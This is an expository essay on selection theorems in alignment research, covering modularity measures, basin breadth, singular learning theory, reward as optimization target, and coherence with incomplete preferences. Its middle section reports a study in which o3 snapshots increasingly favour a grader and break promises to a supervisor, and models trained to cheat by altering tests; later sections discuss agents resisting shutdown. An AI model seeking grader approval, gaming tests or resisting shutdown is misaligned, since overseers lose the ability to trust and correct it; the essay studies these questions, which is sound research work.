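Every one of these results also depends on how the researchers measured modularity. The usual score in biology, *Q*, compares the connections inside each module with the number expected by chance:

Q = Σ [*e*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)²].

The sum runs over the modules, *m* is the number of connections in the whole network, *e* is the number inside the module, and *d* is the number of connection ends attached to the module's nodes. For example, two triangles joined by a single line have seven connections in total, three of them inside each triangle, and each triangle has seven connection ends. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.18, and *Q* is about 0.36. Investigators look for the division into modules that gives the highest *Q*.

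The score suits a diagram of dots and lines, but a neural network also has weights and nonlinear responses. Two strong connections can cancel each other out, and a node that never activates may have strong connections that do nothing. Different ways of turning a network into a diagram can therefore give different results. The team found that one measure could detect statistically significant modularity in a network where another detected none. The belief that modern networks are modular was also in doubt. Daniel Filian, who co-wrote some of the research behind it, told the team that when his group repeated its experiments with a different measure, the networks were no more modular than expected by chance.

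The team wanted to measure how much information the parts exchange. Mutual information, the obvious candidate, can be high even when the parts exchange nothing, because it measures how many bits one part's activity reveals about another's. In the team's example, a network counts the ducks in a picture and, separately, the shadows. If ducks cast many of the shadows, the two counts will rise and fall together, so the mutual information will be high although no signal passes between the parts.

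Subtracting the information both parts could have obtained from the input does not help. A trained network is normally deterministic, so the input fixes everything that happens inside it, and the subtraction leaves nothing. Yet a part that receives the result of a long calculation has gained something it would otherwise have had to compute.

The team proposed running the network on its training data and recording how often part B takes each value. They would then run it again with B set to values drawn from that record, regardless of the input, and measure how much the activity of part C depends on those values. In the duck example, forcing the duck count to change would not change the shadow count, so the measure would correctly show no exchange. The team had tried the idea on a thought experiment about coin tosses but had no proof that it was right. A full measure would still have to search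 for the best division into modules, and they had not settled how many modules to allow or whether single neurons were the right units to sort.

### Ten experiments

By June 2022 the team had more theories than results, because only one member was writing code for experiments. On June 16 they published a list of ten experiments and invited readers to run them.

One reader tested the first, on randomly varying goals, in a modern image-recognition network. The network saw two handwritten digits side by side and had to give their sum, *x* + *y*. In the varying version, it had to give *ax* + *by*, where *a* and *b* were random whole numbers between −8 and 8 that changed after every ten passes through the data. The reader then replaced one digit, kept the other, and measured how much the network's internal activity changed. In a perfectly modular network, the part that handles the unchanged digit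 should not react. The average change was 0.68 for the fixed goal and 0.55 for the varying one, over roughly four runs of each. Once or twice, the network with varying goals learned nothing. The reader concluded that varying goals had some effect but was unhappy with the measure. That criticism is fair, because activity can change less for reasons unrelated to modules.

The team started on two others themselves. They compared measures of modularity, which gave the conflicting answers described above. They also tested whether modular solutions to the retina task lie in broader optima and reported, without figures, that this seemed to be true in simple networks.

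The last two posts in the team's series contain no results for the rest of the list, including the logic-circuit half of the 2005 experiment, even though Kashtan still had the code and was happy to share it. The list also included a test of whether networks become modular simply because they are large. A hundred parameters can interact in 4,950 pairs, and a million in about 500 billion. Perhaps an optimizer can't handle that many interactions and finds good solutions only by setting most of them close to zero. This would explain why brains are modular and tiny simulated networks are not, and the team considered it easy to test.

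### Orthogonal features and broad basins

The final post, from August 2022, moved from modules to the breadth of optima, or basins. If training tends to find broader basins, it selects for whatever makes a basin broad. In *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) proposed an explanation of basin breadth for networks that have reached perfect loss, meaning they make no errors on the training data.

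Write *f*(*x*) for the network's output on input *x* and θ₁, θ₂ and so on for its parameters. At a perfect solution the slope of the loss is zero, so for small changes only the curvature matters. If the loss is half the squared error, summed over the training examples, the curvatures form a table with the entries

H*ⱼₖ* = Σ (∂*f*/∂θ*ⱼ*)(∂*f*/∂θ*ₖ*),

where the sum runs over the examples. Each derivative describes how the output responds to one parameter, and the team treated these responses as the network's features. Two features are orthogonal if their products sum to zero over the training data.

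A network with two parameters shows how this works. Let its output be *f* = *au* + *bv*, where *u* and *v* are quantities computed from the input, and let there be four training examples. Suppose that (*u*, *v*) takes the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The features are orthogonal, because the products of *u* and *v* are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Changing *a* by δ and *b* by ε then raises the loss by

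2δ² + 2ε²,

so the basin is a round bowl.

If *v* equals *u* on every example, the same changes raise the loss by 2(δ + ε)². Raising *a* and lowering *b* by the same amount then leaves the loss unchanged. The bowl has become a trough, flat along one diagonal and twice as sharply curved along the other. The network has two parameters but only one independent feature, so it can move any distance along the bottom of the trough without making an error.

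The size of the features matters as well as their number. If *v* is orthogonal to *u* but only takes the values 0.1 and −0.1, the loss rises by 2δ² + 0.02ε², so the parameter *b* can move ten times as far as *a* for the same increase in loss. In general, a basin is broader when the network has fewer independent features than parameters and when the features are small. The argument extends Vivek Hebbar's *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, which traces flat basins to networks that discard information distinguishing one training input from another.

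The algebra is sound for this case, but it does little to explain modularity, because no term in the formula refers to modules. Features that depend on separate parts of the input tend to be independent, and independent features make a basin narrower. So if the modular retina networks really had broader optima, the cause must have been fewer or smaller features overall, which the formula does not predict. The team hoped instead that orthogonal features would replace neurons as the basic units of a better measure of modularity.

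A commenter called carboniferous_umbraculum objected that the derivation treats the output as a single number, whereas most networks produce many, and that the formula is no longer as simple with an arbitrary loss function. The commenter also doubted that these derivatives are what interpretability researchers mean by features, which are patterns that a network detects, such as a dog's head. Bushnaq defended the approximation but agreed that it was only "a suggestive hint" and did not derive the right definition. In a later write-up, the commenter argued that the calculation uses no facts about neural networks and would apply to almost any smooth function, so one should not expect it to reveal much about neural networks in particular.

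In reply to that critique, Hebbar wrote that his post had not held up well and that he no longer believed the precise form of his claim mattered for practical networks. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* describes a period when everyone was enthusiastic about using basin broadness to measure how well networks generalize, and says that it "mostly stopped being fashionable".

The team set out to find a comprehensive theorem, or a small set of them, specifying when modularity arises in any kind of system. They instead ended with an approximate result about breadth, a proposed ingredient for a measure and a few preliminary experiments. A theorem about agents yielded a corollary on modularity in 2026, but the corollary concerned how information is organized and came from a different line of work.

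Bushnaq later worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. He was the corresponding author of *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which lists his address at the safety organization Apollo Research. The paper starts from the fact that many parameter settings implement the same network. If the output depends only on the product of two weights, for instance, then 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 are the same network, and an investigator who looks at the weights separately will see a difference that doesn't affect the output. The announcement of this paper and its companion, *The Local Interaction Basis*, cites work linking basin breadth to generalization, especially singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models with this kind of redundancy. The companion looks for a description of a network in which features interact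 as little as possible. In 2025 Bushnaq also co-wrote papers on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a network's weights into simple components, only a few of which are needed for any one input.

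## The objection that training does not select for optimal systems

Most of the theorems on Wentworth's 2021 list describe the best possible system of some kind, but training rarely produces that system. People who raise this objection can mean three things. Training may stop before it reaches the best system. It may produce a system that pursues something other than its training score. Or a search that moves in small steps may be unable to reach the best system. These claims need different evidence and count against different theorems.

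### Stopping short of the optimum

Developers stop training when the budget runs out or the gains become too small to pay for, so nobody seriously disputes that training stops short of the optimum. The strength of the objection depends on how much of a theorem's conclusion still holds for a system that is good but not optimal.

The forecaster from the gooder regulator theorem, who bets on rain with only a note to go by, makes a convenient test. Suppose a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains is equally likely to cost anything from zero to a dollar. If the true chance of rain is *r* and the forecaster acts as if it were *b*, they buy whenever the price is below *b*, and their expected profit is

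*rb* − *b*²/2.

This is highest when *b* equals *r*. Any other value of *b* costs them (*r* − *b*)²/2.

Under Wentworth's theorem, a forecaster needs different notes for evenings with a 60 percent and a 70 percent chance of rain. But a forecaster who writes "65 percent" on both loses only an eighth of a cent per bet, or about 0.6 percent of the best possible profit, so selection would need a great many mornings to favor a more careful rival. By contrast, a forecaster who wrote "50 percent" for evenings with a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance would lose 8 cents per bet, or 39 percent of the best possible profit. Low regret therefore requires coarse distinctions but not fine ones, and Wentworth's theorem gives no threshold between them. Theorems published from 2024 on assume only bounded regret, not exact optimality.

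### Whether systems pursue their reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded actions more likely. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejected the inference that systems selected for high reward will want reward. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward, and argued that training would probably not produce one.

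Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing trash and cans, so the update strengthens the link between seeing trash and picking it up. By the time the robot is clever enough to understand what the button does, it is disposed to clear away trash. It can predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave trash on the floor, so it has a reason not to press it.

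He also answered the selection argument. Selecting for something does not in general produce a system that pursues it. For example, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but did not produce animals that have this as their goal. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets its reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

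Some learning algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table of how much reward each situation leads to, and repeatedly passes these values back to the situations that come before. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually propagate back to the agent's location, and the agent would travel to get it. Turner replied that real agents don't meet the conditions of such proofs. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a sensible one will leave much of the world unexplored, possibly including the reward button. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment.

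In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, agreed that gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, won't find optimal policies. But he saw no reason for it to miss policies that pursue reward. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than trying to do the task, so he expected training to favor pursuing reward over time. He thought the comparison with people was weak evidence because human brains do much more than search for reward.

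The disagreement was largely about how closely reward matches the task during training. Christiano argued that limited exploration would make an agent learn the task instead of the reward only if the two coincided perfectly. Lukas Finnveden gave the example that an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes thought that an agent might come to want the task, the reward or both, depending on its first few successes. Other features of training, such as penalties on complexity, might then preserve a policy that scores slightly lower. He would have written that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward.

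Turner also imagined an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, worth 1 point each, and could get a blueberry worth 100 by going through a maze. The agent foresees that getting the blueberry would retrain it to chase blueberries, so it stays out of the maze. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to foresee the retraining would also foresee the 100 points, and he bet that an existing planning algorithm, EfficientZero, would go for the blueberry. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern took a similar position, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

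### A measurement on o3

Language models complicate Turner's account, because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. In 2022 he said he had not tried to analyze this case. He later dropped one of his arguments because, if a model already has the concept of reward, training can reinforce reasoning that uses it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how far training has this effect, using four snapshots from a reinforcement-learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. A model that seeks the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed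 about the grader.

They trained two copies of a snapshot on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then tends to use the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's. The documents had to give the two authorities opposing preferences because, in earlier trials that gave only one authority's preference, models inferred that the other authorities shared it.

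Three such choices of style, six pairs of authorities and two directions required 36 trained copies per snapshot. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew from the early snapshots to the late ones, though on some tasks the growth was small or uncertain. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, the tendency to favor one of them changed comparatively little.

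A further test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The late snapshot broke its promise 87 percent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completed tasks and leadership that wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time when those preferences were reversed. The early snapshot broke its promise 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. The late snapshot's rate was already close to 87 percent before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

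Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by altering the tests. On one choice of style, the original version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version that cheated.

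The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The study also uses a broader concept than Turner's. His reward optimizer would give up the task to get the reward, but in the promise test the reward was for completing the task. The measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, so the results don't refute Turner's claim about what systems ultimately want. But he expected reward to be at most a secondary motive, which is hard to reconcile with a swing from 9 to 87 percent, at least on this task.

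### Solutions that training can't reach

Evolution and gradient descent both work locally: each step uses information only about designs close to the current ones. In a comment on the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Bushnaq, who had worked on the modularity project, considered a solution made of 1,000 pieces that do nothing useful until every one is in place. No partial arrangement improves the score, so the search wanders at random until it happens on the whole solution. That takes on the order of

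e^(1000*c*)

steps, where *c* is a constant that probably depends on the algorithm. If the pieces instead form chunks that each improve the score a little, the time depends mainly on the largest chunk. For chunks of 50 pieces, it is on the order of e^(50*c*).

With *c* = 0.1, finding all 1,000 pieces at once takes about 3 × 10⁴³ steps, more than any computer could perform. Finding them in twenty chunks of 50 takes about 150 steps per chunk, or about 3,000 in total. But Bushnaq gave no value for *c*, and the step counts depend heavily on it. With *c* = 0.01, even finding all 1,000 at once would take only about 22,000 steps, which is feasible.

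The chunks can also build on one another. In another of his examples, a network learns two mechanisms of size 50, then a connection of size 30 that joins them into a solution of size 120. With *c* = 0.1, the three stages take about 320 steps in total, while finding the whole solution at once takes about 160,000. Bushnaq wrote in a footnote that he had not properly worked out the argument mathematically or tested it.

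He pointed to the subset parity problem as a case where chunks don't help. Each example is a random string of zeros and ones, and the learner must predict whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. If there are ten hidden positions and the learner has found nine, the tenth is still equally likely to hold a zero or a one, so the learner's answers are no better than chance and its score doesn't show that it is close. Ten hidden positions among 100 can be chosen in about 17 trillion ways. According to Bushnaq, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows exponentially with the size of the solution, so for most practical purposes it can't learn the larger cases.

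Yet other methods solve the problem easily. Each example gives one equation about which positions count, and linear algebra can solve for them after little more than 100 examples. A selection theorem based only on the task and the space of possible solutions would not account for this difference between methods.

### Broad and robust optima

Wentworth anticipated part of the objection in the original version of *The Plan*, where he wrote that real search processes find optima that are both broad and robust. An optimum is robust if small changes in the environment don't ruin it. A betting rule that works only in an unusually wet year is not robust. Because training and evolution both work from limited samples of the environment, they should tend to eliminate rules that depend on the peculiarities of one sample.

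According to Wentworth, informal arguments linked such optima to modularity, good generalization, compression of information and goal-directedness, but nobody had good formal versions. One of his own sketches went wrong at the first step. He reasoned that weak interactions between parameters make a basin broad. For two parameters, the relevant quantity is

*pq* − *s*²,

where *p* and *q* are the curvatures of the loss along each parameter and *s* is the strength of their interaction. Weakening the interaction makes this quantity larger, and Wentworth took a larger value to mean a broader basin. In fact it means a narrower one. If *p* and *q* are both 1, raising *s* from 0 to 0.9 more than doubles the basin's area. A reader queried the step, and Wentworth conceded that he might well have made a sign error.

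Even with the right formula, breadth would answer only some of the objection. It helps with early stopping because a broad optimum is surrounded by many solutions that are nearly as good, so training need not reach the exact optimum. It might also help with goals. If a system that pursues the task and one that pursues the reward earn the same score, training might favor the one with the broader basin, though nobody has shown which that is. But a broad basin may still be hard to reach. Bushnaq suspected that the time to reach a solution depends mostly on how wide the passages into its basin are, and a large basin can have narrow passages.

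### Singular learning theory

Curvature, which the modularity team used to measure breadth, is also a crude measure. If the loss is *a*⁴, its curvature at the best point is zero, as it would be if the basin were perfectly flat, but the loss does rise on either side. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures volume instead. It considers all parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the best and asks how fast their volume shrinks as ε does. Close to the optimum, the volume is roughly proportional to

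ε^λ,

where λ is called the learning coefficient. A lower λ means a broader basin. For a loss of *a*², λ is 1/2, so making ε 10,000 times smaller makes the range of acceptable values 100 times narrower. For *a*⁴, λ is 1/4 and the range becomes only 10 times narrower.

AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks. A Bayesian learner starts by giving some weight to every parameter setting and shifts the weight toward those that predict the data better. After *n* examples, it approximately favors the region with the lowest value of

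*nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the average loss per example at the best point in the region. Suppose one solution has a λ of 50 and another has a λ of 10 but a loss that is higher by 0.001 per example. The learner prefers the broader, less accurate solution until it has seen about 530,000 examples, then switches to the other.

This is close to what Wentworth had asked for. It is a mathematical statement about which solutions a learning process favors, it specifies how much breadth counts relative to accuracy, and it doesn't assume that the process selects the most accurate solution. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a 2025 talk by Jesse Hoogland, uses the same geometry to explain why neural networks generalize to new data. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that singular learning theory, or something like it, was probably a necessary foundation for understanding how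 networks represent the world, though he didn't think it answered that question directly.

But networks don't learn by Bayesian updating. A Bayesian learner compares every parameter setting on all the data, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from its starting point. Subset parity shows how much the two can differ. Each example rules out about half of the remaining subsets, so a Bayesian learner that considers all 17 trillion will almost certainly identify the right one after 50 examples. Gradient descent doesn't consider all the subsets, so it can't find the right one by elimination. In *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, a published conversation, one participant proposes assuming that sampling from a Bayesian learner's final weights adequately describes gradient descent. This description clearly fails for parity, and how well it holds for ordinary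 tasks is an empirical question. Bushnaq considered the standard theory a good tutorial for the more realistic case of local learning, which still needs its own theory.

The formula can also mislead about Bayesian learners, because it is exact only in the limit of unlimited data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that for networks with many parameters, the errors at realistic amounts of data may be enormous. For example, a parameter *b* along which the loss rises by only *b*²/1,000,000 adds as much to λ as one along which the loss rises steeply. But with 10,000 examples, moving *b* by 1 raises the total loss by just 0.01, so the basin is practically flat in that direction.

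### Which theorems each claim damages

Early stopping is the biggest problem for theorems that assume exact optimality, including the coherence theorems and the gooder regulator theorem. A trained system may keep some dominated strategies because they barely reduce its performance. The Kelly criterion describes a process that unfolds over time, but it too is less informative about the short run. In the earlier example, where the ideal stake was 20 percent of wealth, a bettor who stakes 19 percent will be only about 5 percent behind after a thousand rounds in the median case, and luck will often produce a larger gap.

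Turner's argument is a problem for theorems that would derive a system's goals from its training signal. If reward and the task always coincide in training, no theorem that assumes only good performance can determine which of them the system pursues. If they sometimes differ, the theorem also needs a premise about whether the system learns to exploit the difference. The argument is less of a problem for coherence theorems, because their utility function is whatever fits the agent's choices and need not match the reward. It has little effect on theorems about world models, since a robot that wants the trash gone and a robot that wants the reward for removing it both need to know where the trash is.

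Limits on what training can reach matter less for a theorem about every system that performs well. If low regret requires a world model, any system with low regret has one, however it was trained. Where training can't achieve low regret, the theorem doesn't apply. The objection is much stronger against theorems about internal organization, because systems organized differently can perform equally well, as Clune and colleagues' perfect networks did. Starting from a learning rule, as Bell and colleagues did, takes training into account but limits the theorem to learners that use such a rule. The result Wentworth wanted most, about separate parts for goals, a world model and search, concerns internal organization, so it would have to overcome this objection.

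## The dispute over coherence and incomplete preferences, 2023

Coherence theorems were Wentworth's worked example of a selection theorem. In February 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that nobody had proved one. He disputed the inference that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximize expected utility, so his objection would stand even if training always found the best possible agent. Wentworth had questioned the same inference in 2019, but four months after Thornley's post he changed his mind and defended it.

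### Committees with a veto

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) described an agent that has either a pepperoni or a mushroom pizza and refuses to swap it for the other. Nobody can drain its money through a cycle of swaps, because it won't make them. The agent doesn't prefer either pizza, but it isn't indifferent between them, since an indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as the swaps were free. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete.

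A committee of two can represent incomplete preferences about pizza toppings. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, each is indifferent to the other's topping, and either can veto any change. If each member scores each pizza, a plain pizza gets (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and a pizza with both (1, 1). The committee accepts a change only if neither score falls, so it will add toppings but never exchange one for the other. Wentworth argued that some committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles.

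He thought such gaps would be common because many systems have internal state. Suppose a traveler prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The choices make sense once "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" count as different states. The traveler can't move between those two states, and so has no preference between them. In a market, the internal state is the distribution of wealth, which the traders will never agree to change for its own sake. A market of utility maximizers can therefore lack a utility function of its own and still be impossible to exploit.

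Wentworth also expected such systems to survive, because the pressures that make systems efficient usually don't penalize dependence on the past. In a comment, he conjectured that behavior like a committee's will generally evolve only in systems that contain a committee. He reasoned that a mutation in a committee produces another committee, which still wastes nothing on cycles, whereas most mutations in other designs would introduce some waste. He had no proof, and left the case of uncertain outcomes as an open problem.

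### The money pump

Thornley's example of a gap is an agent that can't choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg tests whether the agent is indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. If the extra dollar doesn't settle the agent's choice, the agent has a gap.

Let A+ be the egg with the dollar, A the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences. If "no preference" meant equal utility, A+ and A would both have the same utility as B, but A+ must have a higher utility than A because the agent prefers it.

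Suppose the agent owns A+. A trader offers the album for it, then offers the egg alone for the album. The agent's preferences permit both swaps, and if it makes both, it ends up with the egg but not the dollar. An agent that tossed a coin at each offer would lose the dollar one time in four. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

Thornley proposed blocking it with a rule that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A+ when it took the album. The egg alone is worse than A+, so the agent refuses the second swap and keeps the album. Refusing is consistent with its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

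He also proved that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent foresees the trades and its strict preferences are transitive. Such an agent will give something up only if the next choice includes at least one option that is no worse than what it gives up. Suppose that choice has two options, and the rule forbids one of them for being worse than what the agent gave up. If the agent preferred the forbidden option to the other, then by transitivity the other would also be worse than what it gave up, and the agent would not have made the trade.

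Wentworth's veto rule of 2019 also blocks this pump, because the agent refuses the first swap. But the rule fails when the trades come in a different order. An agent that starts with A, and could swap it for B and then B for A+, refuses the first swap and so never gets A+. Thornley pointed this out in a footnote, and Wentworth's later argument rests on the same kind of loss.

### The missing theorem and the replies

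Thornley went through the results that people usually cite as coherence theorems. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
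- Independence: mixing both options with the same chance of some third thing doesn't change which it prefers.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

The theorem does not involve losses. Savage's theorem has the same form but also derives the agent's probabilities. Dutch book arguments concern losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

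That leaves money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how an agent chooses. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a money pump for each of the four axioms, but the money pumps for the three axioms other than completeness assume completeness, so they fail if the argument for completeness fails. DragonGod had already complained that coherence theorems assume complete preferences, and Thornley showed how much of the case for coherence depends on that assumption.

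One commenter called the post's title plainly wrong and wrote that, by the same reasoning, one could say there are no impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's theorem has assumptions. The commenter also doubted that the writers Thornley cited believed every advanced AI must maximize expected utility, since an AI could fail to do so in some case that never comes up. Thornley replied that he was attacking a weaker claim, that every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. This answers the second complaint, because his rule removes the vulnerability whether or not anyone would exploit it.

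The same commenter asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Another reader suggested three: a system for which comparing everything would take too many resources, one that copies human values, including their gaps, and one trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

Gustafsson objected that the rule abandons decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. When the agent holds the album and the trader offers the egg, the dollar is already gone, so the agent has no reason to care that it could have kept the dollar. He added that avoiding money pumps can't by itself justify the rule, because an agent can also avoid them by completing its preferences.

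Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires completeness. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) argues that it doesn't. But Thornley pointed out that a forecast about AI needs a different premise, that advanced systems will *in fact* ignore the options they gave up. A process that eliminates agents for losing money does so whatever their reasons for acting, so it will spare an agent that follows Thornley's rule. It will also spare an agent with complete preferences, so Gustafsson's second point still holds that protection from money pumps doesn't lead selection to favor either agent.

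### Contracts that close the gaps

Thornley wanted to use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem, which is to design a useful agent that lets people switch it off. An agent that prefers the shutdown button unpressed has a reason to stop people from pressing it, while one that prefers it pressed has a reason to press it itself. Thornley hoped that an agent with a gap in its preferences between the two would do neither. He developed the idea in an entry for the AI Alignment Awards contest. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) later gave up continuity too, so that an instruction to shut down outweighs any amount of success at other tasks.

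The contest entry led Wentworth to revisit a conversation from more than a year earlier, in which Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, had argued that committees of utility maximizers will eventually merge into a single maximizer. In June, Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) retracted the 2019 claim in *Why Not Subagents?*. They argued that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, because the members of the committee could do better by signing a contract.

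In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. They value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. They then get a single offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. With the vetoes in place, they keep what they have, which is worth 1.5 to John and 2 to David on average. If both give up their vetoes, they are equally likely to end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which raises the averages to 2 for John and 2.5 for David.

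If they start with anchovy 80 percent of the time, the same contract hurts David, whose average falls from 2.6 to 2.2. A randomized contract fixes this. When they sign, John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one quarter. They still end up with anchovy 80 percent of the time, but they get pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 20 percent, which raises each man's average by 0.2.

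Wentworth and Lorell generalized this to any case structured like the egg and the album, where the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third and either of them. They called such preferences strongly incomplete and argued that some randomized contract always moves probability from a worse option to a better one. If preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function can represent them, with any remaining gaps treated as ties. They concluded that an agent with no dominated strategy is a utility maximizer. Their reply to economists who deny that markets behave like utility maximizers was that somebody should then be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts.

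They offered the argument as an intuitive sketch and listed some of its weak points. It needs several conditions:

- The members ignore future offers when they trade, but consider them when they sign the contract. This makes sense if a designer, evolution or gradient descent fixes the preferences beforehand.
- The members agree about how likely each offer is.
- The offers covered by the contract have some chance of arriving.
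- Contracts are binding, and bargaining does not break down.

Commenters objected to the last two conditions. In one example, John and David each want to live, but an accident has killed David. No later trade can exchange John's life for David's, so a contract that depends on such a trade is useless. Wentworth accepted that when a trade has no chance of happening, the system is merely indifferent between completing its preferences and leaving them alone. Another reader cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, they can't always be relied on to make a trade that would benefit both.

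### Foresight

Thornley replied that John and David lose out because their veto rule ignores the future, not because their preferences are incomplete. He proposed a broader rule, Caprice, which forbids any sequence of trades if another available sequence ends with something at least as good for every member and better for at least one. The agent may choose arbitrarily among the rest. An agent that starts with the plain egg and foresees both trades will take the album if that leads to the egg with the dollar, and so will get the dollar. If no such series of trades is available, it can still choose arbitrarily between the egg and the album.

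This left the contract argument with a dilemma, because an agent that foresees the trades can avoid the loss without completing its preferences, while one that doesn't foresee them never learns what it missed and so has no reason to change. Only something outside the agent, such as a designer or a training process, could detect the loss and complete the agent's preferences. Thornley granted that gradient descent might do this, but he didn't think it would save the traditional argument, in which advanced agents complete their own preferences to avoid losses.

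Even an outside designer may gain nothing. In another of Thornley's examples, a shortsighted agent must choose A or B. Half of the time, choosing B would have led to an offer of A+, so choosing A was a mistake. The other half of the time, choosing A would have led to an improved version of B, so choosing B was a mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability *p*, its chance of a mistake is

0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5,

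whatever *p* is. Making the agent always choose A would complete its preferences without reducing its mistakes. If the first situation occurs 60 percent of the time, always choosing B lowers the chance of a mistake to 40 percent. To get below that, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can follow Caprice.

Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. He suspected that Thornley's small examples worked because they implicitly assigned most trades zero probability. Thornley extended the rule to uncertain offers. If the agent has a 50 percent chance of being able to swap the album for A+, it can treat taking the album as a gamble and compare that gamble with keeping the egg. The extension answers the point about uncertainty, but Thornley conceded that another problem Wentworth had noticed remained. In all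 these examples, the agent is indifferent to completing its preferences, so it has no reason to resist if training or its own later decisions complete them. This matters a great deal if its willingness to shut down depends on its preferences staying incomplete.

### Petersen's proofs

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (August 2023) supported Thornley's side of the argument with theorems. Petersen adapted a rule of Bradley's for choosing among options that can't all be compared. His version lets an agent pick any plan that is acceptable now, unless another such plan was strictly better at an earlier stage. He proved that agents who follow this rule avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains, including under uncertainty, with no limit on the number or complexity of the choices.

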